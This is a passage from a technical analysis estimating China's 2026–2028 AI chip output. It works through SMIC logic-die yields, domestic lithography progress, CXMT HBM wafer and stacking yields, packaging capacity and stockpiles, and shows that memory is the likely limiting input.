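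Yield is the least certain part of the calculation. Under the Poisson formula, a 40 percent yield for 666-square-millimetre dies implies that 83 percent of SMIC's phone processors work. If only 70 percent do, as in Epoch AI's example, the yield of the larger dies drops to 18 percent and the total falls to 3.8 million. Clustered defects and spare circuits could explain some of the difference, but the range remains wide.

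SemiAnalysis had published a similar capacity figure earlier. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this conservative. If every wafer went to Ascend dies, they wrote, SMIC could make tens of millions a year. The formulas support this, as the following table shows for a yield of 40 percent and dies of 666 square millimetres:

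| Wafers per month | Dies a year on Grunewald's allocation | Dies a year if every wafer goes to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 6.5 million | 17 million |
| 60,000 | 8.6 million | 23 million |
| 80,000 | 11.5 million | 31 million |

The right-hand column is the logic part of a mobilisation ceiling. It is more realistic than most such ceilings because the same production line can make phone processors and AI dies. SMIC would need new masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) but wouldn't need to rebuild the fab. Patel and colleagues argue that China could manage with fewer domestically made phone processors, because companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still get theirs from TSMC. That would stop being true if the United States cut those companies off from TSMC too.

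The same formulas can reveal mistakes. Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size, before losses to defects. They probably meant millions per year, since a 40 percent yield would give 7.7 million working dies a year.

Annual output also depends on when capacity is added. If SMIC's capacity rose steadily from 45,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 60,000 at the end, it would average 52,500 for the year. Using 60,000 for all twelve months would overstate the year's wafers by 14 percent. Some wafers started late in the year would also not become finished chips until 2027.

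The SemiAnalysis and Grunewald estimates agree closely. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC's dies could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough memory, compared with Grunewald's 4.7 million. However, both use 60,000 wafers a month, so their agreement is weak evidence that this figure is right. The figure could also be too low for China as a whole, because Huawei is building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these fabs' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026.

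### Whether SMIC's capacity is scarce

Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production after 2025. Until then, Huawei had relied on more than 2.9 million dies obtained from TSMC in violation of export controls. They expected this stock to run out by mid-2026, but thought SMIC could easily replace it and that HBM would become the limit. As further evidence, they noted that China had asked American negotiators to relax controls on HBM, but hadn't asked for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This is suggestive, though China may have chosen its request partly by what it thought it could get.

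Other sources disagree. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields for large AI dies on N+3 and concludes that the process won't be viable for them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names chip manufacturing as China's first bottleneck because controls on equipment make large-scale production more expensive, though "chip manufacturing" can include memory.

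In November 2026, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported that SMIC was running close to full capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expected a severe capacity crunch in 2027 that would last until at least the middle of 2028. He thought computing chips might stay scarce even after the supply of AI-related memory had caught up. But SMIC also has many older production lines, so the company as a whole could be close to full capacity while its advanced lines had capacity to spare. The AI-related products that Zhao named as growing faster than expected, which were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, don't need a 7-nanometre process.

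We can test these claims by working backwards from the number of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, of which 430,000 are 910Cs and the rest are versions of the 950. If SMIC made all the dies and a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would need about 5,500 wafers a month at the defect density implied by a 40 percent yield on the big dies. With Epoch AI's more pessimistic defect density, it would need about 10,800, which is still only 18 percent of the estimated capacity of 60,000. SMIC's capacity would limit Huawei's 2026 output only if that estimate were several times too high or other products took most of the wafers.

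Other products do use many of the wafers. Fifty million phone processors a year would need about 13,000 wafers a month at a 70 percent yield, and Grunewald's allocation leaves only 15,000 a month for all of SMIC's other advanced customers. Both sides could therefore be right, because Huawei may have all the logic dies it can use while smaller designers such as Cambricon compete for what is left. Extra dies for those designers would increase China's total AI chip output only if the designers also had the memory to go with them.

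TechInsights's warning about yield seems more relevant to cost than to whether China can make the chips. A commercial foundry would find it hard to accept a 35 percent yield on a 400-square-millimetre die, but the Chinese government may be willing to pay for the defective dies. According to Epoch AI, one version of the 950 was already in mass production in early 2026.

Logic could become scarcer later. Huawei plans a fourfold increase in performance from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only 20 percent, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them. If density and area were the only sources of improvement, each chip would need more than three times as much logic silicon. Huawei could also respond to the memory shortage by putting more computing power on a chip for each gigabyte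 of memory, and Epoch AI notes that this could make SMIC's wafer supply the bottleneck.

### China's own lithography machines

All of China's 7- and 14-nanometre capacity uses ASML's DUV tools, according to Patel. China therefore needs ASML's parts and engineers as well as its machines. Tom's Hardware reports that a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban companies from selling immersion tools to SMIC and four other Chinese companies, and from servicing the tools they already have. Without servicing, uptime would probably fall. In the invented fab, a drop in uptime from 80 to 60 percent would reduce output from 58,400 wafers a month to 43,800.

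China has made the most progress with dry tools. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the leading Chinese maker, can mass-produce a dry scanner suitable for 90-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. In November 2026, Global Times quoted a company statement that SMEE's dry tools had processed more than 10 million wafers on major Chinese chipmakers' production lines, with an operating rate above 92 percent. If the company counts each exposure as a wafer and a tool exposes 150 an hour, eight tools could have reached that total in about a year. The claim is therefore plausible but doesn't imply a large fleet. Dry tools can replace imported ones on a chip's less demanding layers, but a 7-nanometre process also needs immersion tools.

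Chinese immersion tools have only recently reached fabs. SMIC began testing one from the start-up Yuliangsheng in September 2025, according to BIN.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna makes the first production models, according to a July 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Aishengna has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and it reportedly plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Reuters source said the machines needed further testing and were still far from matching ASML's.

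Days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that fabs had begun to validate them, a stage that comes before production. Tom's Hardware found no public evidence that any chipmaker was using Chinese immersion tools for high-volume manufacturing, and thought widespread use before 2028 or 2029 unlikely. "Mass production" in the headlines therefore refers to making the machines, not to using them to make chips for sale.

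The planned numbers are also small next to ASML's. ASML shipped 131 immersion tools in 2025 and, according to BIN.ua, plans to expand its capacity for them by 30 percent in 2027. Twenty Chinese machines would equal about an eighth of ASML's 2027 output. If those machines were as fast and reliable as the tools in the invented fab, they could support another 58,400 wafers a month, about as much as SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. Early machines will almost certainly be slower. Some of their critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have held back production.

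China's EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. In October 2026, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the Russian-language article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month, the start-up Langdao Silex drew attention with a prototype EUV light source, one component of such a machine. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports a claimed power of just over 15 watts, compared with about 250 watts for the sources that ASML introduced for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to have measured the light where it is created, while ASML measures it further along, after some has been lost. Langdao showed the device at a trade fair without switching it on.

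Accounts differ on whether China has a complete EUV prototype. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that a Chinese EUV machine is at the prototype stage, while Tom's Hardware doubts that China is close to assembling even a prototype scanner. No primary source has confirmed earlier claims in Chinese media that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV in 2025 and mass production in 2026.

There are reasons to discount such announcements. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, interviewed two South Korean professors about China's motives. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suggested that China wants to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and can attract more money by publicising prototypes.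 Ahn also said that China had announced a 193-nanometre machine some years earlier, but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

Forecasts of when Chinese machines will matter vary by up to a decade. They come from the bank UBS, as reported in The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, from Patel, and from AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*:

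| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | High-volume manufacturing in two to five years | No viable alternative to ASML within a decade |
| Patel | Fully domestic by 2030, perhaps about 100 DUV tools a year | Working tools by 2030, but not many |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial scale in the mid-2030s | Commercial scale in the late 2030s |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A tool that works in a laboratory can satisfy Patel's EUV forecast, and he notes that ASML needed another five to seven years to reach mass production. The AI Futures Project based its dates on ASML's history. China might move faster because it knows the technology works and can study imported DUV machines, but it has to replace a network of 5,100 suppliers largely by itself. Patel called his figure of 100 DUV tools a year "a shot in the dark".

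The differences between these forecasts matter little for estimates of Chinese logic output up to about 2028, because nearly all of the wafers will come from ASML tools that China already has or can still import. After that, an analyst has to decide how many domestic immersion tools to count. The best evidence would be a fab that uses them to make chips for sale.

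## Estimating memory and packaging output

On the central estimates, SMIC could make enough logic dies for more than four million Ascend 910Cs a year. Each chip also needs eight HBM stacks and packaging capacity. The supply of stacks can be estimated in much the same way as the supply of logic dies, but HBM goes through an extra manufacturing stage with its own yield.

### From DRAM wafers to HBM stacks

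A memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer, tests them, and stacks the working ones on a base die, which passes signals between the stack and the processor. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) link the layers. The number of working stacks is

stacks = DRAM wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

HBM has become faster with each generation, from HBM2 through HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4. A typical HBM3 die holds about 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so a 16-gigabit die measures about 100 square millimetres, and about 640 of them fit on a 12-inch wafer. Eight dies make a 16-gigabyte stack, so a wafer with no losses would produce 80 stacks.

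Real wafers produce far fewer. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis study, model CXMT's 8-high HBM3 (stacks of eight DRAM dies) with a die yield of 35 percent and a stacking yield of 70 percent. One wafer then goes like this:

1. 640 × 0.35 = 224 working dies
2. 224 ÷ 8 = 28 stacks started
3. 28 × 0.7 = about 20 working stacks, or 314 gigabytes

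That is enough memory for 2.4 Ascend 910Cs, before any packaging losses. If CXMT used 24-gigabit dies, fewer would fit on each wafer, but the wafer would still yield about 310 gigabytes. Gigabytes are therefore a safer unit than stacks, which can hold different amounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, an HBM3E stack holds 24 gigabytes with eight dies and 36 with twelve. A million 36-gigabyte stacks hold 2.25 times as much memory as a million 16-gigabyte ones.

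Testing the dies before stacking them is essential, because one bad die can ruin a whole stack. If CXMT stacked untested dies with a 35 percent yield, the chance that all eight dies in a stack worked would be 0.35⁸, or about one in 4,400.

Even with good dies, each layer is another chance for a crack or a failed connection. If every layer has the same, independent chance of success, the stacking yield is that chance raised to the power of the number of layers:

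| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 95.6% | 70% | 58% | 49% |

The bottom row matches the 70 percent yield that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT. At the same yield per layer, CXMT would lose about 40 percent of its 12-high stacks, and each failed stack would waste twelve good dies instead of eight. TrendForce also calls TSV yield a critical bottleneck in stacks of 12 or 16 layers.

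The table is approximate because layers don't always fail independently. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) explains that Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time, while SK Hynix heats the whole stack and connects every layer at once. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method, which makes more stacks per hour and removes heat better but is worse at keeping thin dies flat. The method also needs a special filling material, and SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese company that makes the version it uses.

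In Wang and colleagues' figures, die yield limits CXMT's HBM output more than stacking does, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Raising die yield from 35 to 70 percent would double output, while perfect stacking would increase it by 43 percent. Stacking could still become the bigger problem if CXMT moves to 12 layers.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio rises with each generation, according to S&P Global's (2026) summary of comments by a Micron executive. TrendForce, also citing Micron, reports that making 100 bits of HBM3E means giving up about 300 bits of ordinary memory.

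Most of the difference comes from density. Ordinary DRAM on a comparable process holds about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, 1.85 times as much as HBM3, partly because HBM dies need room for the TSVs and a much wider interface. If only 69 percent of 12-high stacks work, the ratio of usable bits per unit of wafer area rises to 2.7. HBM dies are also harder to make, and if 80 percent of them work, compared with 90 percent of ordinary dies, the ratio reaches 3. With 16 layers and the same success rate per layer, it would be 3.4. Making the base die in a DRAM fab adds a little more.

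The ratio is much higher for a company with poor yields. If 80 percent of CXMT's ordinary dies work, a wafer of ordinary DRAM gives it about 1,900 gigabytes, or six times as much as a wafer of HBM. CXMT therefore has a strong commercial reason to make little HBM, especially while ordinary memory is expensive.

### CXMT's output in 2026

Two published forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 differ more than threefold. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), which Grunewald co-wrote, gives a best guess of about 7 million for all Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 chips. The article calls these "dies", but its chip estimate is consistent only with stacks. Seven million stacks would supply 875,000 packages at eight stacks each, and 612,500 would work at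 the article's packaging yield of 70 percent. Seven million single dies would supply fewer than 80,000 chips.

The wafer figures may explain the gap. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was using about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that to rise to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses the same figures in its model of Huawei's production, but treats each one as the rate reached at the end of the year.

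Timing makes a large difference when production is growing this fast. Applying the monthly figure of 30,000 wafers to all of 2026 gives 360,000 wafers and, at CXMT's modelled yields, 7.1 million stacks. But with Epoch AI's five-month lag, chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity rises in a straight line, that is at most about 111,000 wafers, which produce 2.2 million stacks. The two results are very close to the two forecasts. AI Frontiers doesn't give a wafer count, so its forecast may come from a different calculation. But getting 7 million stacks from 111,000 wafers would require 79 percent of the memory on each wafer to end up in working stacks, which is more than SK Hynix reportedly achieves.

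The same method gives these figures for later years:

| Chips finished in | HBM wafers started in time | Stacks at CXMT's modelled yields | Stacks at a 50% overall yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 111,000 | 2.2 million | 4.4 million |
| 2027 | 385,000 | 7.5 million | 15 million |
| 2028 | 726,000 | 14 million | 29 million |

On this path, China would reach 7 million stacks a year in 2027. Better yields would matter as much as new equipment, since doubling the overall yield would add as many stacks as doubling the number of wafers.

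Epoch AI assumes that another Chinese maker, XMC, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sends all of it to Huawei, which would add about 200,000 stacks in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes DRAM plants that three other Chinese companies have built or planned, with a combined capacity of more than 300,000 wafers a month. That capacity is for ordinary DRAM, and much of it still had no equipment in 2026, so it is a poor guide to HBM output in the next year or two.

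CXMT's wafer allocation to HBM is uncertain. OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, a South Korean article on Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek, reports that CXMT plans to use 20 percent of its 2026 DRAM capacity for HBM. That would be 60,000 to 70,000 wafers a month, at least twice what Wang and colleagues expect. But CXMT's prospectus for its 2026 share offering doesn't mention HBM, and ordinary memory provided about 99 percent of the company's revenue in 2025.

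The mobilisation ceiling for memory is much higher than any of these forecasts. Patel and colleagues write that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafers. At the modelled yields, 150,000 wafers a month would produce about 35 million stacks a year. But in September 2025 CXMT had not yet built the tooling to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Memory companies often state their HBM capacity as the number of wafers on which they can form TSVs, which is the better figure for a near-term estimate. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that found CXMT had probably stockpiled enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

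CXMT's foreign competitors operate on a much larger scale. TrendForce reports industry estimates that put Samsung and SK Hynix at 150,000 to 200,000 HBM wafers a month each, three to four times as many as Micron. If SK Hynix's overall yield is about 70 percent, it makes 14 to 19 times as much HBM as CXMT would at 30,000 wafers a month.

### What the reports of late 2026 put in doubt

By autumn 2026, some evidence was available to check these models. A Reuters report of 28 October, published in The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, cited two people familiar with CXMT's plans who put its HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers, and one of the sources expected limited production to begin within two months. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state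 of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

The reported yield of 20 to 30 percent for HBM3E fits the models well. It is no worse than Wang and colleagues expected, since they assumed about 25 percent for HBM3 and thought 12-high stacks would do worse. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, a second-hand Turkish report, gives a yield of 25 to 30 percent for 8-high HBM3 but adds that about 80 percent fail final approval. A final yield of 20 percent would reduce the estimate from 2.2 million stacks to 1.8 million.

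Reuters defines yield as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specifications, which could mean finished stacks only. On that less favourable reading, losses among individual dies would reduce output further. A stacking yield of 25 percent combined with a die yield of 35 percent would leave 9 percent of the possible output, or about 800,000 stacks.

The number of wafers is in more serious doubt. If CXMT's monthly HBM wafer starts rose in a straight line from 5,000 to 30,000, it would have started about 16,500 wafers in June. Those wafers should have become more than 300,000 stacks by November, with a similar or larger number every month after that. This is hard to reconcile with Downing's finding or with a plan to begin "limited production" around the end of the year. Mujtaba had already reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had delayed its HBM3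 to the second half of 2026. If CXMT started half as many wafers as in the model and 20 percent of the possible stacks worked, it would supply only about 900,000 stacks for chips finished in 2026.

Volume production may also be happening without outsiders knowing. Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM, but Downing notes that Huawei doesn't name the manufacturer. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design that doesn't follow the industry standard, which reports about CXMT's standard HBM3 and HBM3E might miss. But a company that could make custom HBM in quantity would probably not be struggling to make the standard kind, since both depend on the same dies and stacking.

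The speed of the memory is also uncertain. The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's version of the 950 for work that needs fast memory, gets 4 terabytes per second from four stacks, or 1 terabyte per second from each. A standard HBM3 stack provides about 0.8. One of the Reuters sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests, and four stacks at that speed would provide only about 3.3 terabytes per second. Huawei would then have to lower the chip's specification, use foreign memory or depend on a faster custom design. A model that only divides the number of stacks by four doesn't account for memory speed.

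Huawei's share of the supply may also be lower than modelled. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, but press reports name Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, as the companies testing the HBM3E. A lower share for Huawei would change who makes China's AI chips more than how many China makes.

All of these reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, and announcements about Chinese HBM have a poor record. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a claim that mass production had begun. More than two years later, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint still described CXMT's HBM capability as "unproven at scale", according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. An estimate of 2 million stacks for 2026 therefore seems optimistic, and 7 million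 seems too high. CXMT could still meet its later targets after a slow start, so the expansion planned for 2027 will be a better test of those targets.

### Slower memory as a substitute

Huawei can avoid part of the HBM shortage by using other memory, as it does in the Ascend 950PR, the slower version of the 950. This chip has almost as much memory as the 950DT, 128 gigabytes compared with 144, but reads it at only 1.6 terabytes per second.

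How much this matters depends on what the chip is doing. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). In both stages, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. With 8-bit weights, each byte read supports about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition.

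The compute die that both versions share can perform about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. To keep it fully busy, the number of tokens that share each reading of the weights must be at least

10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

This comes to about 313 tokens for the 950PR and 125 for the 950DT. A 2,000-token prompt is more than enough for either chip, so the slower memory hardly matters during prefill. During decode, each user contributes only one token per reading. The 950PR would need more than 300 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy, even ignoring the data it must store and read for each user's conversation.

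For a single user, decode speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth. If the chip has to read 100 gigabytes of weights for every token, the 950PR can produce at most 16 tokens per second and the 950DT at most 40. An operator can run prefill on the 950PR and decode on the 950DT, so the 950PR can be useful despite its slower decoding.

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is probably similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones and laptops. Huawei was mass-producing the chip in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. In a picture said to show the 950PR, what appear to be memory modules are also too far from the compute dies to be HBM. However, OhmyNews describes the memory as Huawei's own HBM, called HiBL 1.0, and Epoch AI accepts that it could be a custom hybrid.

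The specifications and supply figures both support Epoch AI's reading. Eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2 would match the 950PR's 128 gigabytes, but even at HBM2's lowest usual speed they would deliver about 2 terabytes per second, which is more than the 950PR does. If Huawei makes the 750,000 units it reportedly planned for 2026, they will need 96 million gigabytes of memory. At CXMT's modelled yields, that much HBM would take about 306,000 wafers, nearly three times as many as the wafer path provides. The memory is therefore probably not true HBM, though it could be a custom stacked design that is easier to make. A teardown could show which type of memory the chip uses.

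LPDDR uses much less wafer capacity than the same amount of HBM. If it is about as dense as other ordinary DRAM, one CXMT wafer could supply the memory for around fifteen 950PRs, compared with two or three chips that use as much HBM.

Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR and GDDR, a type of graphics memory, unsuitable for running leading models at large scale or for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models generate a lot of text. But Nvidia sells a chip with GDDR that has similar arithmetic speed and bandwidth to the 950PR, so there is a market for such products. Software can also reduce the need for bandwidth. For example, storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data to read, with some loss of accuracy.

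Demand for the faster version remains strong. OhmyNews reports that the 160,000 Ascend chips DeepSeek has announced for a data centre in Inner Mongolia are 950DTs. They would need 640,000 HBM stacks before packaging losses, a large part of what China could plausibly make in 2026. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips with slow memory, according to Epoch AI, though a worse shortage could change that. Using slower memory raises the number of chips a country can make, but it doesn't remove the need for HBM in decode.

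### Packaging capacity and yield

The usual measure of advanced packaging capacity is the number of interposer wafers that a company can process each month. The number of chips is then

chips = interposer wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

provided that there are enough logic dies and HBM stacks to fill them.

The number of packages that fit on a wafer depends on the size of the interposer, which TSMC measures in reticles. One reticle is the maximum die size, about 850 square millimetres. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's largest CoWoS packages will grow from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. Even ignoring waste at the edges, a 12-inch wafer has room for only 15 interposers of the 2026 size, 8 of the 2027 size and 5 of the 2028 size. A company that moved all its production from the 2026 size to the 2028 size would need three times as many wafers to make the same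 number of packages. Each package would hold more silicon, however, so computing power per wafer wouldn't have to fall.

A 910C contains eight HBM stacks and two logic dies. Because a failed package can waste everything in it, each working chip uses an average of ten stacks and 2.5 dies at an 80 percent packaging yield, or 11.4 stacks at 70 percent. Among published estimates, Epoch AI assumes a yield of 80 percent and AI Frontiers 70 percent, while the lower end of Patel and colleagues' range is 2 million stacks divided by eight, with no losses. At an 80 percent yield, those stacks would make 200,000 chips instead of 250,000.

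Packages with fewer parts are easier to assemble without a defect. If each die or stack has a 98 percent chance of being attached successfully, a package with two logic dies and eight stacks has a yield of 82 percent. One with two dies and four stacks, like the 950DT, has a yield of 89 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a yield measured on one product may not apply to another.

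Packaging was recently the input that limited production of Nvidia's chips. In September 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the shortage of AI chips on CoWoS packaging capacity and said TSMC could meet only about 80 percent of its customers' needs. In October 2024, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that CoWoS capacity would more than double that year and probably double again in 2025, but that this would still not be enough. Together, these expansions would more than quadruple capacity in two years. A packaging shortage can therefore ease faster than a shortage that requires new fabs, though demand may grow just as quickly.

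### Whether packaging could limit China

Packaging probably doesn't limit China's AI chip production in 2026. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Export controls are also looser on much of the equipment for bonding dies than on lithography tools. Wang and colleagues expect packaging to be easier for CXMT and its partners than making and stacking the dies.

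China needs only modest packaging capacity while HBM remains scarce. A 910C's two logic dies and eight HBM stacks would take up roughly 2,500 square millimetres of interposer, allowing for gaps, and about 15 interposers of that size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 750,000 chips with HBM in 2026. If all of them were the size of a 910C, they would need about 5,200 interposer wafers a month at an 80 percent packaging yield. The actual number would be lower because the 950DT is smaller.

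Packaging could well become the binding constraint if the United States suddenly relaxed its controls on HBM and China obtained much more of it. Packaging the 5 million 910Cs that SMIC's dies could support would take about 35,000 interposer wafers a month, almost seven times as many. Even TSMC needed about two years for its fourfold expansion.

Stacking HBM and packaging AI chips may also require the same production lines, which an inventory count of Chinese packaging firms could easily miss. JCET and Tongfu package finished chips and are building capacity to form TSVs and stack memory dies for CXMT. Engineers and machines that are stacking HBM can't attach it to processors at the same time.

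Huawei's plans for larger dies, or more dies in each package, will also make packaging harder. Low yields on these larger packages could reduce output well before China runs out of packaging lines. Epoch AI's forecasts through 2028 assume that HBM remains the limiting input, and Epoch AI notes that they would become upper limits if packaging or logic ran short first.

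## Combined estimates for China and the United States

Limiting-factor analysis can now combine Grunewald's median for Chinese logic dies with the two published forecasts of HBM output. For the Ascend 910C, with two dies and eight stacks, and at AI Frontiers' packaging yield of 70 percent, they give these ceilings:

| Input | Supply in 2026 | Packages it allows | Working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
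| Logic dies | 9.4 million | 4.7 million | 3.3 million |
| HBM stacks, higher forecast | 7 million | 875,000 | 613,000 |
| HBM stacks, lower forecast | 2 million | 250,000 | 175,000 |

Nobody publishes a reliable figure for China's packaging capacity, so we assume in the table that China has enough. Memory is the input that limits production in both forecasts.

### How far logic is from binding

On the higher memory forecast, China could use only 1.75 million of its 9.4 million logic dies, so die output would have to fall by 81 percent before logic limited production. On the lower forecast, it would have to fall by 95 percent, to 500,000.

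An error of 81 percent would probably require more than one mistake. The wafers Grunewald assumes would hold 21.6 million dies before losses, so for yield alone to explain the error, it would have to be as low as 8 percent. A yield of 18 percent, which follows from Epoch AI's phone-processor example, would still give 3.8 million dies, twice as many as there is memory for. At that yield, logic dies would limit production only if SMIC also gave AI chips less than half the wafers Grunewald assumes.

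China would need 37.6 million HBM stacks to use all 9.4 million dies. That is slightly more than CXMT could make if it devoted 150,000 wafers a month, over half its capacity, to HBM. HBM supply would then roughly match die supply, unless SMIC also switched its phone-chip wafers to AI chips.

A calculation with one best guess per input doesn't show how sure the answer is, so Grunewald used a Monte Carlo simulation. The method works like this:

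1. The analyst gives each uncertain input, such as wafer starts or yield, a range of possible values and says how likely each one is.
2. A computer picks one value for each input at random and calculates the output.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The middle result is the median, and the range that contains the central 90 percent of results is the 90 percent interval.

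The simulation can also count how often each input is the scarcest. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true number of dies is within a factor of two of 9.4 million, and a 90 percent chance that the true number of HBM stacks is within a factor of three of 3.7 million, the geometric mean of the two forecasts. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, logic is the scarcer input in only about one draw in 600. The median output is about 320,000 working chips, with a 90 percent interval from 110,000 to 970,000. An analyst with these beliefs could therefore be almost certain that HBM limits production while remaining uncertain about output by roughly a factor of three in either direction.

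The errors may not be independent, because tighter controls on chipmaking tools would hurt both SMIC and CXMT. That would make logic even less likely to be the limiting input, since logic and memory supplies would tend to be low together. A more serious problem is that a simulation can only vary the inputs it contains. If it leaves out stockpiled memory, or a chip that doesn't need HBM, running more draws won't reveal the omission.

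### Dies and memory in stock

To include stockpiles, an analyst replaces each year's production with the amount that chipmakers can use in that year:

usable supply = stock at the start of the year + production + purchases from abroad − stock at the end

Huawei built up large stocks of both main inputs, logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, it bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of China's 13 million foreign HBM stacks. About 7 million arrived in the month between the announcement of American controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

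Both the 910C and the older 910B need four memory stacks per die, so the TSMC dies needed 11.6 million stacks, slightly fewer than China had. But Epoch AI assumes that only 80 percent of the memory, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. That would have left Huawei slightly short of memory for its TSMC dies, even before it used any dies from SMIC.

Epoch AI then works out how much of Huawei's share was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80 percent of packages work:

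1. Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs from late 2024 to the end of 2025, which used 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million stacks.
2. It made about 610,000 910Cs, which used 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million stacks.
3. That left 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 = 2.8 million stacks.
4. Those are enough for 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 more 910Cs.

Adding these 2.8 million stacks to the lower forecast of domestic HBM raises the number of possible packages from 250,000 to 600,000. All 2.9 million TSMC dies, added to SMIC's output, would not increase this number because China already has more dies than it can use.

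The estimate of leftover memory is uncertain because it is a small difference between large numbers. Each additional 910C that Huawei made before 2026 leaves memory for one fewer afterwards, and outside estimates of its 2025 production disagree. If Huawei received 70 percent of the foreign memory instead of 80 percent, only 1.5 million stacks would remain, enough for 150,000 chips. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

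### Huawei's four sources of memory

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Memory | Chip | Number of chips | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably LPDDR | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Huawei's reported plan |
| Foreign HBM acquired before 2026 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpile accounts and distributors' revenue |
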